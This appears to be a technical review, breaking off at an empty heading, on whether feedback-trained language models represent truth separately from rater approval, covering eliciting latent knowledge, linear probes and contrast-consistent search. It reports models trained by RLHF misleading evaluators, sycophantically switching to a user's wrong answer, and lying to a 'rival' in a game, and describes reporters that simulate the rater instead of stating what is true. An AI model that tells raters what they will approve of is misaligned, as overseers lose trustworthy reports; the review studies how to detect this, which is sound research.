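# Do feedback-trained language models represent what is true separately from what raters would endorse?

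## What it would mean for a model to represent truth and approval separately

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, to make it an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training includes feedback training, and the best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Polite Liar* (2025), a critique of confident error in language models, lists the stages of RLHF. The model first imitates good examples. People called raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model generates answers, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. In some variants, another model does the rating.

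This procedure rewards rater endorsement, which is the approval of whoever scores the answers. Raters mostly approve of true answers, but they also like confidence and polish, and they miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF raised human approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also judged wrong answers to be correct substantially more often than before RLHF.

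A model that earns high ratings may have learned to work out what is true and report it, or to work out what the rater would endorse and report that. Where raters judge correctly, both policies give the same answers and earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the ratings which one the model learned. We also can't infer from high ratings that the model represents the rater's verdict at all, because it could have picked up persuasive habits without doing so.

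### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, poses the problem using an imagined vault that guards a diamond. A trained predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed plan of action for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks the plans whose footage they like. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly without representing the swap or the tampering somewhere in its computation.

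The natural remedy is to ask it. Developers attach a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two quite different reporters that would pass this training:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
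- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the action sequence, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

A model that reports what is true and a simulator of the human viewer give the same answers on every training case, so their loss (the error that training reduces) is identical. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the viewer. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

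Better labels only partly solve the problem. A trusted operator could devise the tampering and then label the footage, using knowledge an ordinary viewer would lack. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a more thorough viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would then fail only on tampering that exploits facts no human knows, and nobody can label those cases.

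Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable *Y* in question. They call it honest if it gives the value *y* that the system's own model of the world makes most probable:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | what the system observes), for every alternative *y*′.

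They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and these follow a learnable pattern, then every system that earns the best possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce the simulator. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's faultless labels, which don't determine how it will treat a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem shows that such training can't rule out a simulator, but not which policy real training tends to find.

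Researchers still use the pair of reporters for language models, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). However, the vault's predictor has to track tampering to predict the footage, whereas a language model might learn which medical answers raters accept without encoding whether they are correct. The term "human simulator" therefore covers both a model that encodes the true answer but gives a different one and a model that encodes only what raters accept. Only the first has a representational gap, because the second encodes no true answer to elicit.

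Christiano and colleagues set a demanding standard for saying that a model knows better than its answer suggests. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and have the right information. The last condition is clearest when the model correctly predicts the consequences of an event it denies. This information can be called "the model's belief" for short, but whether it is belief in a fuller sense is a separate dispute. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, use, and uniformity across domains as criteria, and argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

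### Reading a property from activations

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). One can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies. If true statements tend to lie further along a line than false ones in a given test, that line is a truth direction for that test, whether or not the model uses it.

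Researchers find directions with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard linear form, which for a yes-or-no property comes down to a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the activation, *w* a list of weights of the same length and *b* a constant. The researcher runs the model on labelled statements, records *h* at a chosen layer and token, fits *w* and *b*, and tests the result on statements held back from the fitting. The simplest recipe, difference-in-means, sets *w* to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Other methods do without labels, among them contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts.

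The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe's scores are closely related to truth but reversed, with false statements usually scoring above true ones.

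Barez and colleagues stress that a high probe score shows only that a property is decodable. Later layers may never use the information, or the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property. One safeguard is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original score is due to the probe's flexibility.

To test use, researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, or removes the direction:

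*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

If the answers then change as predicted, this is evidence that later computation depends on the information along that line. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### What a "truth" probe might be reading

At least six properties can pass for truth in an experiment, because on ordinary questions they all tend to give the same verdict.

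| Property | What it records | When it parts from the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Whether the statement is true | Never |
| The model's belief | Which answer the model's own information favours | The model has absorbed a common error |
| Rater endorsement | Whether whoever scored answers in training would approve | A program contains a bug that raters overlook |
| User agreement | Whether the answer matches what the person in the conversation has said | The user announces a wrong answer |
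| A persona's opinion | Whether the character the model is playing would assert it | The character is a Ptolemaic astronomer |
| The coming output | Whether the model is about to write it | Instructions demand a wrong answer |

The rater, the user and the persona are easy to confuse. The rater scores answers during training and need never appear in the conversation, while the user is the person asking the question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a model that correctly picks helium in a multiple-choice science question, then switches to hydrogen when the prompt contains an opinion in favour of hydrogen. A rater with the answer key would have marked hydrogen wrong. The model may have learned to agree with users because raters favoured agreement, but a direction that tracks the user's opinion does not necessarily represent what raters would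 endorse.

A model can also be given a persona whose beliefs need not be those of any real person. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to adopt personas such as a dogmatic follower of Ptolemy, then asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. A rater who wanted good role-play might well endorse the false answer, which is another reason to distinguish truth from approval. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction separating claims people in a character's era believed from claims they didn't believe was almost at right angles to the truth direction.

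The model's upcoming output is perhaps the hardest alternative to rule out, since a model that answers correctly is about to write the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a probe fitted on correct answers could equally well have learned to track the truth or the upcoming output. The table also omits another property a probe may track, which is whether an answer follows instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues also asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". On a test of this kind with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they examined tended to rank wrong answers that followed the instruction above right answers that didn't.

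### Crossing truth with endorsement

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements, half of them true, and knows what raters would say about each.

| | Raters would endorse | Raters would reject |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 50 | 450 |

Suppose truth and endorsement agree on 900 of 1,000 statements. A probe that reads only endorsement, but reads it perfectly, would score 90% on truth, with an AUROC of 0.90. It would get all of the other 100 wrong, and only those can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Testing on new statements with the same mix would not reveal the problem.

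*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials is a probe for both. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to one. In a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game from rewards, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, though they had about twice as many examples to learn from and may have relied on a retained copy of the prompt. Even so, the truth was still in the activations, although the first probe's score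 suggested it was gone.

Researchers can fix this by filling all four cells of the table, ideally equally. With 250 statements in each cell, the endorsement-only probe's accuracy on truth drops to 50%. Researchers can then test whether a truth probe ranks true statements above false ones, both among endorsed statements and among rejected ones. They can also test whether an endorsement probe ranks endorsed statements above rejected ones, both among true statements and among false ones.

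Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives the arithmetic for such a design. Write *A* for the average activation of true, endorsed answers, *B* for true and rejected, *C* for false and endorsed, and *D* for false and rejected. Then

truth direction = ½[(*A* − *C*) + (*B* − *D*)],

endorsement direction = ½[(*A* − *B*) + (*C* − *D*)].

The two directions add up to *A* − *D*, the difference a researcher gets by comparing approved truths with rejected falsehoods. Any such contrast contains both directions, and whichever is stronger in the activations determines how the contrast ranks the conflict cases, *B* and *C*.

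In Lu's experiment, the model itself endorsed or rejected each answer by saying afterwards whether it believed the answer was correct. In four models of up to 14 billion parameters, the *A* − *D* contrast often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This is a failure if the probe is meant to detect facts, but it is roughly what a good probe of the model's beliefs should do. A test of truth against *rater* endorsement should therefore use only questions whose answers the model demonstrably knows, so that its beliefs match the facts. To filter questions in this way, Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers from the model acting as an ordinary assistant and drop the question if the model disagrees with the facts.

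It is hard to find real ratings where truth and approval conflict, because the raters must be wrong about an item that both the model and the researcher get right. Experimenters often replace rater endorsement with an opinion stated in the prompt, the views of a character, or errors the model has been trained to make on cue, as in the work of Mallen and colleagues. A model that represents truth separately from one of these stand-ins need not represent it separately from rater endorsement.

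### Three claims that need separate evidence

To say that a feedback-trained model represents truth and approval separately, and that this matters, is to make three claims.

For a model to represent truth and rater endorsement separately, both must be decodable from its activations. Probes must recover each property on new examples and outperform the same probes fitted to random labels.

The two representations are distinct only if, when truth and endorsement conflict, the truth probe still ranks by truth and the endorsement probe still ranks by endorsement. These conflicts are the real test. A wide angle between the probes' directions suggests that the representations are distinct, but probes with different directions may still respond to the same property.

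**The model uses the representations.** The philosopher Harding, whose criteria are discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires that activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information in its task. If a model is a human simulator, which answers as raters would, pushing its activations along the endorsement direction should change its answers where truth and endorsement conflict, while pushing along the truth direction should change little. The pattern should reverse for a direct translator, which reports what it represents as true. Harding would also require that a representation can be mistaken. *Representation in large language models* rejects this condition, but the condition suggests a useful check. A model that misjudges its raters should give the answer it wrongly expects them to like.

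The first two claims do not guarantee the third. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction from which a probe read the true bit perfectly, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. The test was crude because it applied the same steering adjustment in every trial, but it gave no evidence that the model used the information the probe could read.

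## Contrast-consistent search: finding a truth direction without labels

A probe that learns from people's labels tends to learn their mistakes too. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. They argued that a model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained for high ratings may output errors that raters can't detect. They doubted that larger models would fix this, because the problem is what training rewards, not what the model can work out.

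Burns and colleagues instead searched the model's activations for a direction with the logical structure of truth. A clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They reasoned that few other features in a model would fit this pattern, so a direction that did was a good candidate for a truth direction. CCS trains a probe to find such a direction without human labels, so the probe can't learn to copy a labeller's errors. But the model may still encode what people would say, and the probe could find that instead of truth.

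### How the method works

CCS starts from a list of unlabeled yes-no questions. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", to make a contrast pair. Any two mutually exclusive answers will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie". The researcher then runs the model on both versions and records the activation at the last token of each, *h*⁺ for "yes" and *h*⁻ for "no".

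These activations differ partly because the last words differ, and partly because one version is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words, CCS subtracts the average of each half:

*h̃*⁺ = *h*⁺ − *μ*⁺ and *h̃*⁻ = *h*⁻ − *μ*⁻,

where *μ*⁺ is the average activation over all the "yes" versions and *μ*⁻ the average over all the "no" versions. Suppose that along some line the "yes" versions average 5 and the "no" versions average 1. A question whose two versions lie at 5.8 and 0.2 then moves to +0.8 and −0.8.

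A linear probe turns each result into a probability that the version is true:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h̃* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2.2 becomes about 0.9, and −1.4 becomes about 0.2.

Without labels, the probe needs some other error to reduce. CCS adds together two penalties and averages the sum over all the pairs:

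consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so training on it alone could produce a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss prevents this by pushing one of the two probabilities towards 0. Training on the confidence loss alone could produce a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.

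If the probe gives 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The losses for other outputs are as follows.

| *p*⁺ ("yes") | *p*⁻ ("no") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
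| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The search begins from a random direction and adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, the finished probe averages its two estimates that the answer is "yes":

½[*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)] = ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

Assigning 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation gives the same loss as assigning 0.2 and 0.9, so the method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the labels and means that no probe can score below 50%.

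They also described a way to identify the false group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that contains these joined statements is therefore the false one, provided the model can evaluate "and". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

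### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which takes whichever answer the model makes more probable. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so they moved the threshold until the model gave each answer half the time. This calibration raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained an ordinary probe with labels to estimate the highest accuracy CCS could reach.

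| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Probe fitted with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (left out of the average) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot answering by 4 points on average across five models. The average omits a sixth model, T0, because its training had already included nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also less sensitive to wording. Across the prompts for each dataset, about nine in number, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answering.

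It was surprising that a method without labels could beat calibrated zero-shot answering, but the margin is small and uneven. T5 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain, and without it the average improvement is under 2 points. CCS got 29% of answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. It closed only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot answering and the probe trained with labels, so the activations held a good deal of usable information that CCS missed.

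The direction carried over between tasks. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. So CCS was finding something general that separated right answers from wrong ones, not merely learning which label was more common in a particular dataset.

None of the six models had been through feedback training. GPT-J was trained only to predict the next word. UnifiedQA and T0 had learned from example tasks with answers, which Burns and colleagues list separately from RLHF. The experiments therefore couldn't show what feedback training does to a model's representations.

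The questions would not have separated truth from rater endorsement in any case, because a competent rater would nearly always approve of the correct answer. The questions include whether a review is positive and which ending better suits a short story. Burns had a plan for distinguishing a model's own view from human opinion, but these experiments did not test it.

### Prompts meant to mislead

In the experiment that came closest to testing for a representational gap, Burns and colleagues used prompts designed to make models answer wrongly. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should go on answering wrongly, even if its activations still encode the right answer.

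Only UnifiedQA was strongly affected. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Among the other five models, the largest fall was T5's, at 2.8 points, and two models improved slightly. Most of the models' outputs were therefore not misled, so their results don't show whether CCS stays accurate when outputs are misled.

Even UnifiedQA's result is hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, and suggest the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. On film reviews, the prefix shifted probability from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant words, including numbers like those in the prefix's answers. The prefix seems more likely to have distracted the model than to have made it output falsehoods that matched the context while still encoding the truth.

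The result also depended on the probe's location. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The prefix did not reduce CCS's accuracy in the encoder, but in the decoder accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

A separate test gives better evidence that activations can hold more than the output does. DeBERTa is trained to fill in hidden words. Burns and colleagues gave it product reviews with no words hidden and placed the word "positive" or "negative" before each review, so the output at the final token was unlikely to be about sentiment. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy using the activations at that token, against 71.6% for a method that used the outputs. But the test didn't ask DeBERTa for an answer, so its outputs weren't wrong answers.

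### How much the logic contributes

Burns and colleagues attribute the method's success to logical consistency, but their own comparisons cast doubt on this. Two methods with no explicit rule about negation were nearly as accurate. The first used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. The researchers subtracted the "no" activation from the "yes" activation in each normalised pair, found the top principal component of the differences, and classified each question by which side of zero it fell on. This averaged 69.2%, or 97% of CCS's accuracy. The second, which looks for a line along which the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 69.8%, or 98%.

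There is a mathematical reason for the similarity, based on a decomposition that Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, also use. Write *X* for the score of a "yes" version along some line and *Y* for the score of its "no" version. Normalising makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*],

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms grow as scores move away from zero, much as the confidence loss demands. The last term adds to the variance when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, much as the consistency loss demands. If every pair scores +1 and −1, in either order, the variance is 4. If both members of each pair always get the same score, it is 0. PCA on the differences therefore already favours directions that are confident and consistent.

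Contrast-consistent search seems to work mostly because of the contrast pairs. Once a researcher has built pairs that differ mainly in truth and subtracted the effect of the words "yes" and "no", the largest remaining difference is often related to truth, and many methods can find it.

Schouten and Bloem tested the confidence and consistency losses separately on Llama 2 7B, using five datasets on which CCS did well and a slightly modified confidence loss. Probes trained on confidence alone had average accuracies between 81% and 100%, depending on the dataset, while those trained on consistency alone averaged between 60% and 70%. Consistency alone does worse because a probe can satisfy it using a direction along which the activations barely vary. Every statement then gets a probability near 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 regardless of which statement is true. The confidence loss steers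 the probe towards directions with high variance instead.

The CCS loss still has some value beyond PCA. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the full stop after the answer, the top principal component scored only 51% on statements about which country a city is in, while CCS typically reached 98%. The second component scored 97%, so truth was well represented there but was not the largest difference within the pairs.

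CCS was erratic on harder datasets. Its accuracy on one inference dataset ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starting points. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, its accuracy at the answer token never exceeded 68%. To find out why, Schouten and Bloem used a related method that ranks several contrasting directions by strength. The contrast pairs in COPA differed in sentiment as well as truth, and the strongest direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. The second strongest predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

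### One direction or many

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reran the experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, keeping only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. A single CCS probe trained on all of these datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, which supports the idea of a shared feature. But probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets. Accuracy is scored using the better of the two possible labellings, so 50% is too low a baseline. CCS still beat the random probes, and Burns pointed out in a reply to the post that going from 75% to 95% would cut the errors to a fifth.

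Roger then asked whether CCS had found the only truth direction or one of several. After finding a probe, he searched for more, each at right angles to all the previous ones. Twenty such probes had similar accuracy on most datasets. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. He concluded that there are many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

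Burns accepted the measurements but not the conclusion. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will divide them, and the resulting probes may all sort statements in the same way. The same discussion gives a toy case in which every true statement is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each axis is then a perfect probe at right angles to all the others, even though there is only one property to find.

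Roger also found that removing the difference-in-means direction reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to about 50%, so the twenty probes do not establish that the models represent twenty kinds of truth. They do show that CCS doesn't isolate all the linearly readable information about truth, which makes its direction a poor choice for experiments that try to delete that information. Whether the probes track different properties remains open, because these datasets weren't built to include conflicts between truth and, say, popular opinion.

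Roger also found that CCS probes often violated the consistency constraints they were trained to satisfy. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. A probe that assigns 0.95 to "yes" and 0.90 to "no" rates both a statement and its negation as likely true, and its loss is about 1.53. Yet its averaged prediction is ½(0.95 + 0.10) = 0.525, which counts as "yes" and may well be correct. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe's outputs behave like coherent probabilities. Burns considered accuracy much more important, and noted that researchers can include the questions they care about in the unlabelled training set.

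GPT-J, the closest of the original models to today's chat models, gave less stable results. When Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS accuracy at the last layer sometimes dropped sharply, although a probe trained with labels still worked. CCS was much more robust when it used activations from eight layers earlier. This is probably because the last layer of a next-word predictor mostly holds information for predicting the next word. After a distracting remark, that information may have little to do with whether the answer was true.

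### Unbalanced questions and later tests

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. Angsten and Hays (2023) point out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that this balancing itself uses the labels, and they found that CCS can fail without it.

The normalising step may explain why. Suppose true statements lie at +1 on some line and false ones at −1. If "yes" is correct for half the questions, the "yes" versions average 0, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If "yes" is correct for 90% of them, the average is 0.8, so a true "yes" moves from +1 to +0.2. If "yes" is always correct, every "yes" version moves to 0, and normalising removes the truth signal along with the effect of the word "yes". Someone checking computer code for sabotage would face this problem, because nearly all the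 available examples would be harmless.

Newer methods that use no labels have also outperformed CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports results for a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and predictable from one another. This method scored 77% on school mathematics problems, 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 68% on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. CCS scored 67%, 63% and 53%, using the best layer and the better of the two labellings.

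*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) retested CCS, PCA, random probes and several prompting methods on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with no post-training. This test therefore also leaves out the effects of human feedback. No method was reliable when the training examples were unbalanced, when some questions had no factual answer, or when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth.

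The last of these problems arose even without an artificial distraction. Canavan and colleagues took political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. The prompt specified which of the two to judge. Most methods did well when the task was to judge political leaning and badly when it was to judge accuracy, because they tended to find political leaning in both cases. Later theorems established that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the consistency loss just as well, so the loss does not prevent this error.

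## The argument that consistency cannot single out truth

The case for CCS rests on the idea that few features in a language model are as logically consistent as truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss does not support this idea, because any set of answers to yes-no questions can have a loss of zero, including the answers a rater would give.

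### Two theorems about the loss

Let *h* be any rule that gives each question *q* a 1 for "yes" or a 0 for "no". The rule could follow the facts, a rater's opinions or a series of coin flips. The first theorem concerns a probe with these outputs for the two versions of each question:

*p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*).

The proof consists of putting these values into the two penalties:

consistency loss = [*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² = [*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)]² = 0

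confidence loss = [the smaller of *h*(*q*) and 1 − *h*(*q*)]² = 0

Because *h*(*q*) is either 0 or 1, one of the two numbers is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero. The probe's final answer is ½[*h*(*q*) + *h*(*q*)] = *h*(*q*), so it reproduces the rule exactly.

Suppose a rater thinks people on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China, and doesn't know that botanists class bananas as berries. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 whenever this rater would endorse "yes" as the answer to *q*.

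| Question | True answer | Answer the rater would endorse | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 7 + 6 equal to 13? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do botanists class bananas as berries? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Could people on the Moon see the Great Wall? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is zero on all four questions, although the probe gets two of them wrong. All 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, including the correct one, would score zero, because the loss compares the probe's two outputs with each other, not with the correct answer.

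A real probe can't reach this perfect score, because the sigmoid function approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. The second theorem shows that the loss doesn't favor truth among imperfect probes either. For any probe and any rule *g*, there is another probe that has the same loss and answers every question as *g* does. The new probe copies the original's outputs where the original agrees with *g*, and replaces both outputs with one minus their value where it disagrees.

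If the original probe outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" on a question, the new probe outputs 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the penalty with a symmetric one, the square of the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.01 for both probes. The conclusion doesn't depend on the symmetric penalty, because swapping the original probe's two outputs also reverses the answer and leaves the original loss unchanged.

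### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that rival probes exist, but not that training will find one or that a linear probe can express one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the outcome depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. CCS may still find truth, but not because its loss singles truth out.

The restriction to linear probes matters most for arbitrary rules, such as "answer yes if the question mentions an animal". Both versions of a question mention the same animal, so a probe that only detected animals would give them the same output and have a consistency loss of 1. A probe with zero loss would have to give high scores to the "yes" versions of animal questions and the "no" versions of all the others. No straight boundary can separate these from the remaining versions using only the presence of an animal and the final word. A linear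 probe can do it only if the activations already represent the combination of those two features as a separate direction. In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors said that plots left out of the paper had shown directions of this kind. A reader who had made many similar plots had never noticed one and found the idea surprising.

Rater endorsement is a much easier case. If a model computes whether a rater would approve of each version while processing it, the activations already contain the information the probe needs.

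Consistency does rule out probes that track some raters' approval. If a rater would approve of a fluent argument for either answer, a probe that tracks approval outputs 1 for both, and the original loss is 2. If the rater would reject both, it outputs 0 for both, and the loss is 1. But raters in feedback training often compare two answers and choose the better one. Apart from ties, they prefer only one answer in each pair, so a probe that tracks preference can achieve a low loss even when one that tracks approval of each answer separately would not.

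### Burns's case for a short list

Burns had already considered that a model might have several truth-like features. In an essay soon after the CCS experiments, Burns argued that researchers could still tell the model's own belief apart from the others, even in a future model that knew things no human did.

The argument begins with a prompt containing very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue the pattern and answer the next question correctly, if it can. To do so, it would help to represent whether the earlier answers were true, just as representing the mood of a passage helps to predict what comes next. Burns put the probability that such a model would represent truth in this way, perhaps after some adjustment to its prompt or training, at about 75–80%. The rest of the case consists of four hypotheses:

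1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. On a random question, it might be useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so. It would rarely be useful to represent what Bill Gates would think, unless the prompt asked.
2. Researchers can list all of these features, using a search like CCS.
3. One of the features on the list is whether the statement is actually true.
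4. Researchers can work out which one it is without using labels.

Choosing one item from a list of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits of information, so choosing from two items takes one bit and choosing from eight takes three. Burns expected to need between one and three bits, but thought that even ten bits, enough to choose from 1,024 candidates, would not change the situation much.

The second hypothesis is hard to satisfy because truth and endorsement are strongly correlated on ordinary questions. If half of 1,000 statements are true, half are endorsed, and truth and endorsement agree on 900, their correlation is 0.8. Burns suggested finding one feature, then searching for another low-loss feature uncorrelated with the first. If the first feature were endorsement, this search would miss truth. Researchers could remove the correlation by choosing questions on which raters are wrong half the time,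 but they would need to know the answers to do that.

For the fourth hypothesis, Burns described a test that would separate "what a human would say" from "what the model believes". Researchers would ask questions that the model can answer but humans can't. A feature tracking human opinion should give each answer a probability near 50%, which amounts to "I don't know". A feature tracking the model's belief should give a confident "yes" or "no".

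Burns also considered a model that represents what a deceptive AI would say. A deceptive AI has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the representations the model uses to simulate it than from those the model uses to simulate an honest system. This difference would let us tell which simulated system is deceptive. The proposal depends on a further guess about how models simulate deception, and Burns presented it only as a rough sketch.

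### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

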